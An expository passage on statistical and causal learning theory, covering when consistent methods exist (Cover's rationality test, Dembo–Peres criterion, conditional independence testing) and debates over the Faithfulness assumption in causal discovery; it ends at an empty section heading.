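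No method can determine from samples of X, Y and Z alone whether A or B is true. If a method returns "A" with probability 0.9 after a million observations when A is true, it wrongly returns "A" with the same probability when B is true, because the data have the same distribution in both cases. At any sample size, its chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most one, so they cannot both approach one as the sample grows.

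Whether a consistent method is possible depends on the kind of data. Suppose researchers could randomly assign people to two groups of 100 and make one group eat a unit more than the other. The groups' average weights would then differ by about 0.8 in A, with a standard error of 0.15. In B the expected difference would be zero, with a standard error of 0.18. This experiment would usually distinguish A from B, which no number of passive observations can do.

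The cancellation can also occur when the variables are not normal. Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, gives an example with three variables that take only the values 0 and 1, in which two states give nonexperimental data the same distribution. But a policy that forces Y to be 0 raises the chance that Z is 0 from 30% to 62.5% in one state and leaves it at 30% in the other.

### How general the problem is

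A simpler pair of graphs is also indistinguishable. If X is standard normal and Y = 0.5X + e₁ as before, we get the same joint distribution by generating Y first, with variance 1.25, and setting X = 0.4Y + e₄, where e₄ has variance 0.8. So with normal variables of this kind, we can't tell from a correlation between two variables which one is the cause.

Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, avoid this trouble by counting two graphs as the same answer if the Markov condition implies the same independences for both. "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" then count as one answer, because neither graph implies that X and Y are independent. Graphs A and B remain different answers, because only B implies that X and Z are independent. So even this easier question has no consistent method if the Markov condition is the only assumption about causes.

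Many researchers get round the problem by adding the Faithfulness condition, which excludes states like A where causal influences cancel exactly.

States close to A are identifiable, but only with a great deal of data. If exercise lowers weight directly by 0.39 instead of 0.40, for example, the cancellation is no longer exact and the covariance of X and Z is 0.01. B implies that X and Z are independent, so enough data will rule B out. But their correlation is only about 0.008, and it takes about 66,000 observations for that to be twice its standard error.

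The total variation distance between two states is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For one toss of a coin, the distance between a chance of heads of 0.5 and one of 0.51 is 0.01. With n independent observations, the distance is at most n times its value for one observation. The probability that a method returns A differs between the two states by at most this distance, because returning A is itself an event. The two states in the diet example are at distance zero, so no number of observations separates them. For an identifiable question, two states with different true answers are always at a distance greater than zero, and more data will eventually separate any given pair. A consistent method must separate all such pairs at once, which is sometimes impossible.

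### Is the chance of heads a rational number?

No method is consistent for the question of whether a coin's chance of heads is a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers such as 1/2 or 3/7. The question is still identifiable, because different chances of heads give the data different probabilities.

To see why, suppose some method were consistent, and list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Take a coin whose chance of heads is a rational number other than r₁. At some sample size n₁, the method returns "rational" for this coin with probability above 2/3. For a fixed number of tosses, this probability changes continuously with the chance of heads, so it stays above 2/3 on a small interval around the coin's chance of heads. We can make the interval small enough to leave out r₁.

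This interval contains a rational number other than r₂. If the coin's chance of heads is that number, then at some larger sample size n₂ the method again returns "rational" with probability above 2/3, and it also does so for every chance of heads in a still smaller interval that leaves out r₂. Repeating this gives a sequence of intervals, each inside the one before. If each interval includes its endpoints, at least one number lies in all of them. That number is not r₁, r₂ or any other number on the list, so it is irrational. But for a coin with this chance of heads, the method returns "rational" with probability above 2/3 at infinitely many sample sizes, so it is not consistent.

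This is much like the demon's strategy, except that the coin stays the same throughout. Its chance of heads is so close to suitable rational numbers that the method returns to the wrong answer again and again, at certain sample sizes.

### Cover's method

Thomas Cover showed that this failure can be confined to a small set of coins. *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable* (Cover, 1973) gives a method for deciding from repeated tosses whether a coin's chance of heads is rational. With probability one, the method makes only finitely many mistakes if the chance is rational, or if it is irrational and lies outside a particular null set. A set of numbers is null if it can be covered by intervals whose total length is as small as you like.

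Cover's method uses a fixed list of the rational numbers, such as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5 and so on. It reconsiders its answer only at certain sample sizes. At each check, it draws a narrow interval around the observed proportion of heads and finds the first number on the list that falls inside. If that number comes early enough on the list, the method accepts it as the coin's chance of heads. Otherwise it returns "irrational". With each check, the interval gets narrower and the method allows numbers further down the list.

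For example, suppose the method makes its j-th check after j⁵ tosses (1, 32, 243, 1,024 and so on) and can then accept only one of the first j numbers on the list. At the tenth check, after 100,000 tosses, the interval extends about 0.0035 on either side of the observed proportion. The number 1/2 is third on the list, so it has been eligible since the third check, but 3/5 is eleventh, so the method cannot accept it before the eleventh check, after 161,051 tosses.

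If the coin's chance of heads is rational, it appears on the list, and the method eventually allows numbers that far down. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from its expected value in the long run, the interval always contains the true chance from some point on. Because the interval's width also shrinks to zero, it eventually excludes every earlier number on the list. With probability one, the method then settles on the true number.

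If the chance is irrational, then from some check onward the method can make a mistake at the j-th check only if the chance lies within two interval half-widths of one of the first j numbers. These stretches of the line have a total length of at most 4j half-widths. With checks spaced as above, the sum of these lengths over all checks is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, applied to lengths instead of probabilities, every number outside a null set falls into these stretches at only finitely many checks. The argument needs this spacing, and Cover suspected that a method which changes its answer too often may make infinitely many errors.

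Cover also applied the idea to numbers revealed one decimal digit at a time. After n digits, the method finds the first fraction on the list that has the same n digits, and returns "rational" if that fraction is among the first 9ⁿ. After five digits of π/10, the first match is 71/226, at about the 25,000th place. This is within the limit of 59,049, so the method wrongly returns "rational". After nine digits, the first match is 51464/163815, at about the 13 billionth place. This is far beyond the limit of about 387 million, so the method returns "irrational". For 1/7, the method wrongly returns "irrational" after one digit, but after five digits it has found 1/7 itself, in eighteenth place.

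The list can contain any set of numbers that one can list, not just rational numbers, including all the numbers a computer program could calculate. Cover thought that physicists could use such a list to judge proposed formulas for the constants of nature, accepting a formula only if its place on the list, multiplied by the error of measurement, is much less than one. In 1971 Armand Wyler had proposed a formula for the fine structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force, and it agreed with experiment to one part in a million. Cover argued that physicists should reject it unless it would come well within the first million on a list drawn up without knowledge of the measured value, and he doubted that it would.

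*A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter* (1975) shows that a method for coins needs only eight memory states if its rule may change with the number of tosses. Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) extended Cover's result to some uncountable sets of means.

The set of chances where Cover's method fails has total length zero, but it extends into every interval. The proof that no method is consistent works inside any interval, however short, so each one contains irrational chances of heads for which Cover's method keeps returning "rational".

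### Which questions have a consistent method?

Dembo and Peres (1994), in *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, dropped Cover's exceptions and asked when a method can, in every possible state, make only finitely many errors with probability one. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) point out that this standard treats the two hypotheses alike, whereas Cover's allows failures under only one of them.

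The criterion uses the weak topology, which, unlike total variation distance, leaves out events whose boundary has positive probability. Suppose one distribution puts all its probability on 0 and another on 0.000001. Their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because the event "exactly 0" has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second. They are close in the weak topology because no instrument of ordinary precision could tell them apart. For coin tosses, the weak topology and total variation distance agree on which sequences of coins approach a given coin.

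Dembo and Peres proved, without further assumptions about the distributions, that a method of the required kind exists if each of the two hypotheses is a countable union of closed sets in the weak topology, relative to the set of possible states. They proved the converse for distributions whose probability densities have a finite integral when raised to some power above 1.

Without such a restriction the converse is false. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, recall Dembo and Peres's own counterexample. Suppose each possible state puts all its probability on a single number between 0 and 1, and the question is whether that number is rational. The irrational numbers are not a countable union of closed sets, but a method given observations with infinite precision could answer correctly after just one.

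Real instruments have finite precision, so Genin and Kelly consider only methods whose answer almost never depends on infinitely fine detail. For independent samples and the usual kinds of data, they prove that a question with at most countably many answers has a consistent method of this kind exactly when each answer is a countable union of closed sets in the weak topology.

The proof adapts the one for data that don't involve chance. If a consistent method exists, an answer is true exactly when, from some sample size onward, the method returns it with probability at least 2/3. For each sample size, the states that meet this condition form a closed set, because the probability that the method returns the answer varies continuously with the state.

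Conversely, if every answer is a countable union of closed sets, an inquirer can list all of these sets together and use the pointer method for ravens, with statistical tests instead of outright refutations. With probability one, the pointer eventually stays on a true set.

The theorem explains why no statistically consistent method can decide whether a coin's probability of heads is rational. The rational numbers are a countable union of closed sets, since each single number is a closed set, but the irrational numbers are not. A closed set of irrational numbers contains no interval. If countably many such sets made up the irrational numbers, then those sets and the single rational numbers would together fill the interval from 0 to 1, which a theorem of René Baire rules out.

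Even when no consistent method exists, one of the hypotheses may still be verifiable in the limit. Genin and Kelly show that, as with data that involve no chance, a hypothesis is verifiable in the limit exactly when it is a countable union of closed sets. So "the chance of heads is rational" is verifiable in the limit, but "the chance of heads is irrational" is not. To verify the first, a method names a particular rational number at each stage. If the true chance is rational, the probability that the method names it approaches one. If the true chance is irrational, the method may go on naming rational numbers forever, but the probability that it names any particular one approaches zero.

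Every rational number has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and vice versa, but this does not by itself explain the failure. Boeken and colleagues compare the rational numbers with the numbers that differ from √2 by a rational number, such as √2 − 1. Each of these sets comes arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1. Yet if the inquirer knows that the chance of heads belongs to one of the two sets, a consistent method exists, because both sets can be listed. The method can go down a joint list and report which set contains the first number that the data do not exclude. No such method exists if all irrational numbers are possible, because they cannot be listed.

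The methods in these theorems need not be computable. Cover noticed this when considering the list of all computable numbers, since no program can always find the first number on that list that fits the data. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) identifies the sets of means for which a computable method can make only finitely many errors with probability one, and shows that for some properties of the mean, no computable method can do this.

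### Testing conditional independence

The same obstacle arises in testing conditional independence, a problem that matters far more in practice. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning X gives no further information about Y. Many methods for learning causal graphs start by testing which variables are conditionally independent, because the Markov condition links graphs to these independences.

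If Z can take only separate values, such as "smoker" and "non-smoker", one can test whether X and Y are independent within each group. If Z is continuous, such as blood pressure measured exactly, everyone in the sample may have a different value. In 2020 Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved that a useful test is then impossible without further assumptions. If a test wrongly rejects conditional independence with probability at most 5%, whatever the true distribution, then it also detects conditional dependence with probability at most 5%, whatever form the dependence takes. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

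Boeken and colleagues use an example from Steffen Lauritzen to show how such cases arise. X and Y are normal variables with variance 1 and correlation 1/2. Z is a normal variable that accounts for the whole correlation, so X and Y are independent given Z. Z has variance 2/n and covariance 1/√n with each of the others, so it varies very little when n is large. For n equal to a million, its standard deviation is about 0.0014. An instrument accurate only to two decimal places would nearly always record the same value for Z, and X and Y would seem dependent given Z. As n increases, these distributions approach one in which Z is constant and X and Y really are dependent given Z. So the set of distributions in which X and Y are independent given Z is not closed.

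Every distribution of X, Y and Z has distributions arbitrarily close to it in which X and Y are independent given Z. One can approximate the original distribution by a finite number of points with a probability attached to each, then move the points very slightly so that no two have the same value of Z. The value of Z then determines both X and Y, which makes them trivially independent given Z. Conversely, every conditionally independent distribution has conditionally dependent ones arbitrarily close to it.

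Shah and Peters's theorem rules out tests with a bound on one kind of error, but does not by itself rule out a consistent method. In 2012 László Györfi and Harro Walk published a proof that a consistent test exists, but in 2021 Matey Neykov and colleagues found a mistake in it. Boeken and colleagues have since proved that no consistent test exists for measurements of finite precision if Z is continuous and any distribution is possible. Each hypothesis contains distributions arbitrarily close to any given distribution, so by Baire's theorem the two hypotheses cannot both be countable unions of closed sets, as a consistent test would require. Unlike in the example with √2, the space of all distributions is too large for an exception. Boeken and colleagues treat the question as open for tests with unlimited precision.

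A consistent test becomes possible if the distribution of X given Z cannot change too abruptly as Z changes. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the inquirer knows a limit on how fast this distribution changes, the conditionally independent distributions form a closed set. Lauritzen's example violates every such limit, because tiny changes in Z go with large changes in X. If Z takes only discrete values, no further assumption is needed.

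### Lin's open problem

Existing results establish when consistency is possible for certain kinds of question, but no general account covers all learning problems. Lin (2025) asked for one in *Open Problem*, a talk given in February 2025. Lin listed four standards, from strongest to weakest: uniform consistency; consistency in every possible state; consistency in almost all states (all except a nowhere dense set), with the added requirement that small changes in the state do not spoil the method's performance; and consistency in almost all states alone. The problem is to determine, for each standard, exactly which learning problems have a method that meets it, whether the task is classification, regression, hypothesis testing or choosing among models.

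Lin noted two partial answers. The work of Vladimir Vapnik, Alexey Chervonenkis and Leslie Valiant shows when uniform consistency is possible in classification, and Dembo and Peres's criterion covers consistency in hypothesis testing. Lin also announced that no method of testing conditional independence is consistent in every state, a stronger result than Shah and Peters's. Lin conjectured that consistency in almost all states is impossible too, even if the probability densities are smooth.

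Boeken and colleagues later removed the restrictions that Dembo and Peres had placed on the distributions, for the case of two hypotheses and measurements of finite precision. They showed that a consistent test exists in this setting exactly when both hypotheses are countable unions of closed sets. They also showed that if the possible distributions do not spread their probability out without limit, a uniformly consistent test of fixed precision exists exactly when the closures of the two hypotheses do not overlap. The closure of a set is the set together with everything it comes arbitrarily close to.

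*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ruf and Ramdas, 2026) answers the related question of when a test can do better than ignoring the data. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) considers learners that see only examples belonging to the target concept and must return a concept from a given class. For concepts over a countable set of possible examples, it gives the exact condition a class must meet for a consistent learner to exist.

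Lin's problem as a whole remains unsolved. The new results concern the two strongest standards and particular tasks. They do not establish which learning problems have a method that is consistent in almost all states, the standard needed for problems like the diet example, where consistency in every state is impossible.

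## Should one add assumptions until a consistent method exists?

When a question has no consistent method, an inquirer can assume that some possible states do not occur and look for a method that is consistent in the rest. Lin calls this the standard solution in causal inference. Its best-known form is the Faithfulness condition, which Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines set out in a 1993 book. Under this condition, the only independences in the data are those that follow from the causal graph by the Markov condition. This excludes the state in the diet example where the two effects of exercise on weight cancel.

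### What Faithfulness makes possible

Under Faithfulness, exercise and weight are correlated if A is true and uncorrelated if B is true. A method can therefore return "B" if the sample correlation is within √((ln n)/n) of zero, and "A" otherwise. This is the coin rule applied to a correlation, and it is consistent for the same reason.

The SGS algorithm extends the idea to any number of variables. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others (which may be empty). Next it looks for chains X–Y–Z in which X and Z have no link. If X and Z are dependent given every set that contains Y, it directs both links into Y. When B is true, the algorithm removes the link between exercise and weight, finds that the two are dependent among people who eat the same amount, and concludes that both affect eating.

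Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, point out that the Markov condition alone justifies every link the algorithm keeps. Removing a link requires assuming Faithfulness. If A were true and its effects cancelled, the algorithm would mistakenly remove the link between exercise and weight.

### Why cancellation seems negligible

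The main defence of Faithfulness is that it excludes almost no parameter values. In graph A, let a be the effect of exercise on eating, b the effect of eating on weight, and c the direct effect of exercise on weight. Exercise and weight are independent only if c + ab = 0. The triples (a, b, c) that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has zero volume in three-dimensional space.

The same argument works for every graph with linear equations and normal errors. Each independence that the graph does not imply requires some polynomial in the coefficients to equal zero. A graph has only finitely many such polynomials, and each is zero only on a set without volume, because none is zero everywhere. An inquirer who spreads probability smoothly over the coefficients therefore gives exact cancellation a probability of zero. In 1995 Christopher Meek proved the corresponding result for variables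 with finitely many values. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) notes that later work extends it to causal models whose equations may take any form.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) add in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that ordinary statistical practice already relies on Faithfulness. Researchers often regress an outcome on many variables and drop those with small coefficients. A coefficient of zero means that the variable is independent of the outcome given the others, so anyone who concludes from this that the variable has no effect is assuming Faithfulness.

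### Other assumptions that exclude as little

Lin objects that many other assumptions also make consistency possible while excluding only negligible sets. Applied to the diet example, Lin's gerrymandered assumption keeps the one cancelling state of A with coefficients 0.5, 0.8 and −0.4 and excludes all the other cancelling states. It also excludes the single state of B that gives the data the same distribution. Under this assumption, a consistent method is to return "A" if exercise and weight are correlated, or if all the sample variances and covariances are within a suitably shrinking margin of those in the retained state, and "B" otherwise. On data from the retained state, this method converges to "A", while a method that relies on Faithfulness converges to "B". Lin argues that designing a method under Faithfulness gives up reliability in the cancelling states, and that their negligibility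 does not explain why one should do so.

Lin's assumption is artificial, but researchers do use rival assumptions in practice. *Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025) considers linear models whose errors all have the same variance, and gives an example in which effects cancel just as in the diet example. In that example, the errors in A all have variance 1, while those in B must have variances of 1, 1.64 and about 0.61. Someone who knew that the error variances were equal would conclude that A is true, though the same data lead to B under Faithfulness. Equal variance is a far stronger assumption than Faithfulness, because almost all combinations of variances are unequal. An inquirer therefore needs a specific reason to believe it.

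A closer competitor is covariance-faithfulness. It requires two variables to be uncorrelated, after linear adjustment for any set of the others, only when the graph implies that they are independent given that set. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that this condition coincides with Faithfulness in linear normal models, so the classical volume argument for those models supports both equally. In general neither implies the other. One of their examples has X₂ = X₁ + N₂ and X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃, where X₁, N₂ and N₃ are independent, have variance 1 and are not normal. Then X₃ = X₁ − N₂ + N₃, so X₂ and X₃ are uncorrelated but dependent. Faithfulness holds but covariance-faithfulness fails, and an algorithm that uses only correlations returns the wrong graph. Kugler and colleagues find no principled reason to prefer Faithfulness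 plus assumptions about the form of the equations over covariance-faithfulness alone.

Whether a set is negligible also depends on the larger set it is compared with. Suppose a lamp lights whenever two fair coins land differently. The lamp and the two coins are independent in pairs, although the coins together determine the lamp, and this violates Faithfulness. Such violations are typical among distributions in which one variable is independent of each of two others taken singly. *Causal Inference* (2025) shows that a distribution drawn at random from this set almost surely has no graph that represents it faithfully. It also notes that the meaning of "at random" depends on how one parameterises the distributions.

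In the volume argument, one chooses a graph first and then draws its coefficients. That is reasonable if the mechanisms in the graph are unrelated, so that the strength of one has no bearing on the strength of another.

### Systems that cancel by design

In a regulated system, the mechanisms are related. Cold weather cools a house directly, but it also makes the thermostat turn up the heating. If the thermostat works perfectly, the indoor temperature is independent of the outdoor temperature, even though the outdoor temperature affects it. In 2013 Holly Andersen argued that the mechanisms that keep organisms in equilibrium are highly likely to violate Faithfulness in this way. Natural selection can tune one effect to offset another, so the coefficients do not vary freely.

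The choice of variables can also produce violations of Faithfulness. In an example from *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025), aspirin at time 0 cures a headache at time 2, and a headache at time 8 causes absence from work at time 10. If the two headaches are unrelated but a researcher records them as one variable, aspirin is independent of absence. An algorithm that assumes Faithfulness may then conclude that absence from work causes headaches, even though the headaches came first. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), problems are also likely with climate data on a grid, where neighbouring points have nearly identical values. Once the value at one point is known, its neighbour's value adds almost no information, even if the neighbour is the real cause.

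One reply to Andersen is that no regulator is perfect. A real thermostat leaves a small correlation between indoor and outdoor temperature, so Faithfulness strictly holds. But Andersen had already noted that near-cancellation causes the same trouble in practice, because a finite sample may not reveal such a small correlation.

Another reply is that the data can expose some violations. In the headache example, aspirin and absence are independent whether or not one takes the record of headaches into account. No graph that links aspirin to headaches and headaches to absence can be faithful to both facts. A cautious version of the SGS algorithm checks for such conflicts and marks the chain as ambiguous. Zhang and Spirtes proved in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that, if no arrow in the true graph is superfluous, a violation can escape detection only if it involves a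 triangle, meaning three variables that are all directly linked. In the diet example, exercise, eating and weight form a triangle in A, and the violation goes undetected because the data fit B perfectly.

### No sample size is enough

Even if Faithfulness is true, it secures only pointwise consistency. Robins and colleagues show this with an example in which X is how much people smoke, Y is a later measure of disease and Z is an unmeasured common cause. In standardised units,

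X = 0.9Z + error

Y = bX − 0.8Z + error

The correlation between X and Y is b − 0.72. If b were exactly 0.72, smoking would have a large effect on disease and yet be uncorrelated with it. Faithfulness excludes this case, so a correlation of zero implies that smoking has no effect. The inquirer can conclude "no effect" if the sample correlation is within √((ln n)/n) of zero, and otherwise draw no conclusion, because a nonzero correlation could be due to Z alone. In every faithful state, the chance of a false conclusion approaches zero as n grows.

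If b is 0.73, which Faithfulness allows, the correlation is 0.01. With 10,000 observations the margin is about 0.03, so the method returns "no effect" about 98% of the time, although each extra unit of smoking raises disease by 0.73 units. More data would correct the error for this value of b, but for any larger sample, some value of b closer to 0.72 causes the same error.

The problem is worse here than with coins, because the effect that a method overlooks can remain large at every sample size. When the coin rule overlooks a bias in a very large sample, the bias must be tiny, and one sample size is enough to distinguish a fair coin from all coins biased by at least 0.01. Robins and colleagues' definition of uniform consistency likewise requires a method to detect only effects above some fixed size. They still prove that no method that ever reaches a verdict is uniformly consistent in such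 problems, whether it uses classical tests, Bayesian tests or scores for competing models.

The impossibility also holds when the inquirer has measured every common cause but doesn't know which variables come first in time. If unmeasured causes are possible, measuring more variables does not help, but a randomised experiment does because it removes the influence of Z on X.

### Strong Faithfulness

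Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, restored uniform consistency for linear normal models without unmeasured common causes by assuming λ-Strong-Faithfulness. Under this condition, if the graph does not imply that two variables are independent given some set of the others, their partial correlation given that set must exceed a fixed number λ in absolute value. Every partial correlation is then either zero or larger than λ in absolute value, so one sample size is enough to distinguish the two cases reliably. With λ = 0.1, a correlation estimated from 1,600 observations has a standard error of about 0.025, so a cut-off at 0.05 is two standard errors from both zero and λ. With λ = 0.01, the same separation takes 160,000 observations. For any fixed λ above zero, some method is uniformly consistent in identifying which independences the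 true graph implies.

But λ-Strong-Faithfulness excludes sets of parameter values that have positive volume. If the effects along the path through eating are 0.5 and 0.8, a λ of 0.1 excludes every direct effect of exercise on weight between about −0.53 and −0.27. It also excludes all weak arrows, even when no effects cancel.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how much of the parameter space the condition excludes. They considered linear models with normal errors of variance 1 and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For three kinds of graph they derived lower bounds on the excluded share. In a tree, where each variable has at most one direct cause, the bound is 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1) for p variables. This is the chance that at least one of the p − 1 coefficients is smaller than λ in absolute value. Graphs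 with several routes between two variables fare worse, because the routes can cancel. For ten variables, their formulas give these minimum shares:

| Graph with ten variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| Links forming a single ring | 99% | 37% | 4% |
| Eight parallel routes from one variable to another | over 99% | over 99% | 64% |

Uhler and colleagues also generated 10,000 random graphs at each of several densities. For graphs with ten variables and an average of two links per variable, the assumption excluded nearly all of the parameter space at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001. The standard error of a correlation is about 0.001 even with a million observations, so most of these models contain some dependence that is hard to detect.

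The figures depend on the uniform distribution of the coefficients. The more common small coefficients are, the larger the shares. Uhler and colleagues also excluded all coefficients below 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value, which helped greatly for trees but hardly at all for dense graphs or for parallel routes, where large effects can also cancel. Some near-cancellations do not mislead the PC algorithm, a faster version of SGS, because it uses only some of the correlations. Counting only correlations between directly linked variables, adjusted for small sets of other variables, reduced the shares slightly.

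The problem also arises with nonlinear models. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, estimated that, for graphs of six variables with an average of one link each, only about half of the distributions met the condition for λ = 0.03, and about 20% for λ = 0.1. In another experiment, they generated 90 data sets from graphs of five variables, fitted neural networks of the same form as those that had produced the data, and compared every possible graph. This procedure recovered the right class of graphs for 26 data sets with 250 observations, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. The data sets that needed 8,000 observations all had an estimated λ below 0.05. More than half of the graphs were still wrong with 8,000 observations, although the data satisfied the usual theoretical assumptions.

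### Weaker conditions

Spirtes and Zhang looked for an assumption weaker than Strong Faithfulness that still allows uniform consistency. Their k-Triangle-Faithfulness condition applies only to triangles. In graph A, it requires the correlation between exercise and weight to be at least k times as strong as the direct effect of exercise on weight, in standardised units. It sets a corresponding requirement for the other pairs, after adjustment for any set of variables that leaves the route through the third variable open. So a correlation may be tiny if the direct effect is tiny too. With k = 0.1 and the other effects as before, the condition excludes direct effects between about −0.44 and −0.36 but allows weak ones.

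Under this condition, Spirtes and Zhang prove that the cautious version of SGS is uniformly consistent for linear normal models without unmeasured common causes. They also assume that the number of variables is fixed and that no variable is almost determined by the others. They count false links and false directions as errors, but not missing links. A related method either estimates the size of each effect or returns "unknown", and its estimates are uniformly consistent. It may miss a weak arrow and estimate the effect as zero, but the true effect is then close to zero.

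Spirtes and Zhang's methods need more computation and use less powerful tests than the PC algorithm. They say it is unclear whether their condition is much more likely to hold than Strong Faithfulness.

More recent methods also avoid errors by answering less often. In simulations for *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026), near-violations were very common for Faithfulness but rare for a weaker condition. An algorithm based on the weaker condition kept false discoveries close to zero, but it often left many chains of variables ambiguous. The PC algorithm and two others made errors on the same data.

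Some algorithms happen to avoid the misleading test. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example with four variables in which two are independent given the others only because of a cancellation. The algorithm first finds that one variable is a later effect, so it never adjusts for that variable and returns the correct answer.

One could instead assume that the true graph has the fewest arrows among those that satisfy the Markov condition. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) notes that this assumption is strictly weaker than Faithfulness if there are no unmeasured variables. The assumption doesn't help in the diet example, where A has three arrows and B has two, because it selects B even if A is true.

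Additional data can help more than a weaker assumption. *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability* (2026) simulated graphs of 20 variables and adjusted the coefficients so that effects cancelled in two triangles. Cancellation increased the errors when a method learned each graph separately, but made little difference when it learned five or more graphs together. Researchers who can intervene on the variables can compare averages before and after each intervention. For linear models, *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proves that this approach requires only that no single coefficient be too small, so large effects can cancel without harm. But researchers often rely on passive observation because they cannot intervene.

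## What can a method still achieve when it cannot converge everywhere?

Adding an assumption such as Faithfulness makes a question easier by ruling out some of its possible states. Lin and Zhang propose keeping those states and requiring a method to meet the highest achievable standard, and they work out what a method must do to meet it. They see a precedent in Putnam and Gold, who stopped requiring that inquiry come to an end but still required convergence in every state. For causal graphs, even convergence in every state is impossible. Lin has also applied the strategy to a harder raven problem, in which the inquirer might never see a nonblack raven even though some exist.

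### A cube of possible states

Lin gives an example in which one can picture every possible state. It has the same two graphs as the diet example, but the variables X, Y and Z take only the values 0 and 1. In graph A, X affects both Y and Z, and Y affects Z. In graph B, X and Z both affect Y. Lin keeps the picture simple by assuming that the inquirer already knows part of the distribution. X is 1 half the time. The chance that Y is 1 is 0.2 when X is 1 and 0.8 when X is 0. If X and Y are both 0, so is Z. The inquirer does not know the chance that Z is 1 in the other three cases. It is p₁ when X and Y are both 1, p₂ when only X is 1, and p₃ when only Y is 1.

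If A is true, the Markov condition allows any values for these three chances, so the possible states fill a cube. If B is true, X and Z must be independent, so Z must have the same chance of being 1 whether X is 1 or 0. That chance is 0.2p₁ + 0.8p₂ when X is 1 and 0.8p₃ when X is 0, so p₃ must equal p₁/4 + p₂. The states in which B is true therefore form a four-sided piece of a plane.

The same piece of plane cuts through the cube, and in the states on it A is true but the influences of X on Z cancel. Each of these cancelling states has a twin in which B is true and the data have exactly the same distribution. For example, if p₁ = 1/2, p₂ = 3/4 and p₃ = 7/8, then Z is 1 with chance 0.7 whatever the value of X, and this can happen under either graph. A method that converges to the truth in one twin converges to a falsehood in the other, so no method converges to the truth in both. Algorithms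 designed under Faithfulness fail to converge to the truth in all the cancelling states but succeed in their twins.

### Where a method converges

Lin and Zhang's next best standard after convergence in every state is convergence almost everywhere, which means convergence in all states except a nowhere dense set. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that the set misses. An open region includes a small ball around each of its points. The plane of cancelling states is nowhere dense in the cube, because any ball that the plane cuts through has room on either side for a smaller ball that the plane misses. The states of B form their own space, where open regions are built from discs instead of balls, so a method that fails throughout even a tiny disc of B's states does not converge almost everywhere.

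A set can have zero volume without being nowhere dense. For example, the points of the cube with all rational coordinates have zero volume, but every ball in the cube contains some of them. Lin and Zhang prefer the topological definition partly because it still makes sense for continuous variables, where finitely many numbers may not be enough to describe every possible distribution and the usual notion of volume no longer applies.

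A method can converge almost everywhere and still fail in more states than it has to. For example, one could change a good method so that it suspends judgement whenever the data look like one particular state of B. It would still converge almost everywhere, since a single point is nowhere dense. Lin and Zhang therefore also require a maximal domain of convergence, which means that no other method converges in all the same states and at least one more.

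A maximal domain is not enough by itself either. A method that always returns "A" has a maximal domain, because it converges in the whole cube, and a method that also converged in some state of B would have to settle on both answers for the same distribution. But the method that always returns "A" fails whenever B is true, so it does not converge almost everywhere.

### How a method converges

Global uniformity, another name for uniform consistency, is the strictest requirement on how a method converges. It implies convergence everywhere, so no method can satisfy it when convergence everywhere is impossible. Lin and Zhang replace it with adherent local uniformity, which requires that whenever a method converges in a state, it converges uniformly over some ball of states around that state.

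Two states count as close only if they have the same graph and similar distributions. A cancelling state and its twin have different graphs, so they are far apart even though their data look the same. All states within a small enough ball have the same graph, and so the same true answer, though their probabilities differ slightly.

One method designed under Faithfulness for Lin's example compares how often Z is 1 when X is 1 and when X is 0. It returns "B" if the two proportions differ by less than the coin rule's margin, and "A" otherwise. Suppose A is true and the chances p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 1/2, 3/4 and 15/16. Z then has a 0.70 chance of being 1 when X is 1 and a 0.75 chance when X is 0. In every state of A within a total variation distance of 0.0125 of this one, the two chances differ by at least 0.025. After 100,000 observations the margin is about 0.011, and the method returns "A" with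 probability above 99.9% in all of these states.

States closer to the plane need a smaller ball and a larger sample. No single sample size works for all the states off the plane, so the method does not contradict the proof by Robins and colleagues that uniform consistency is impossible even under Faithfulness.

The method based on Lin's gerrymandered assumption fails the new requirement, even though it converges to the truth almost everywhere and its domain is maximal. It converges to the truth in one cancelling state and gives up that state's twin. In all the other cancelling states it converges to "B", and every ball around the state it gets right contains some of these others. A tiny change in the probabilities could therefore turn a reliable method into one that is almost certain to be wrong.

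Lin compares adherent local uniformity to a condition on knowledge that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. Roughly, the condition is that someone who knows a truth would still believe it if it were true in a slightly different way.

### The best combination

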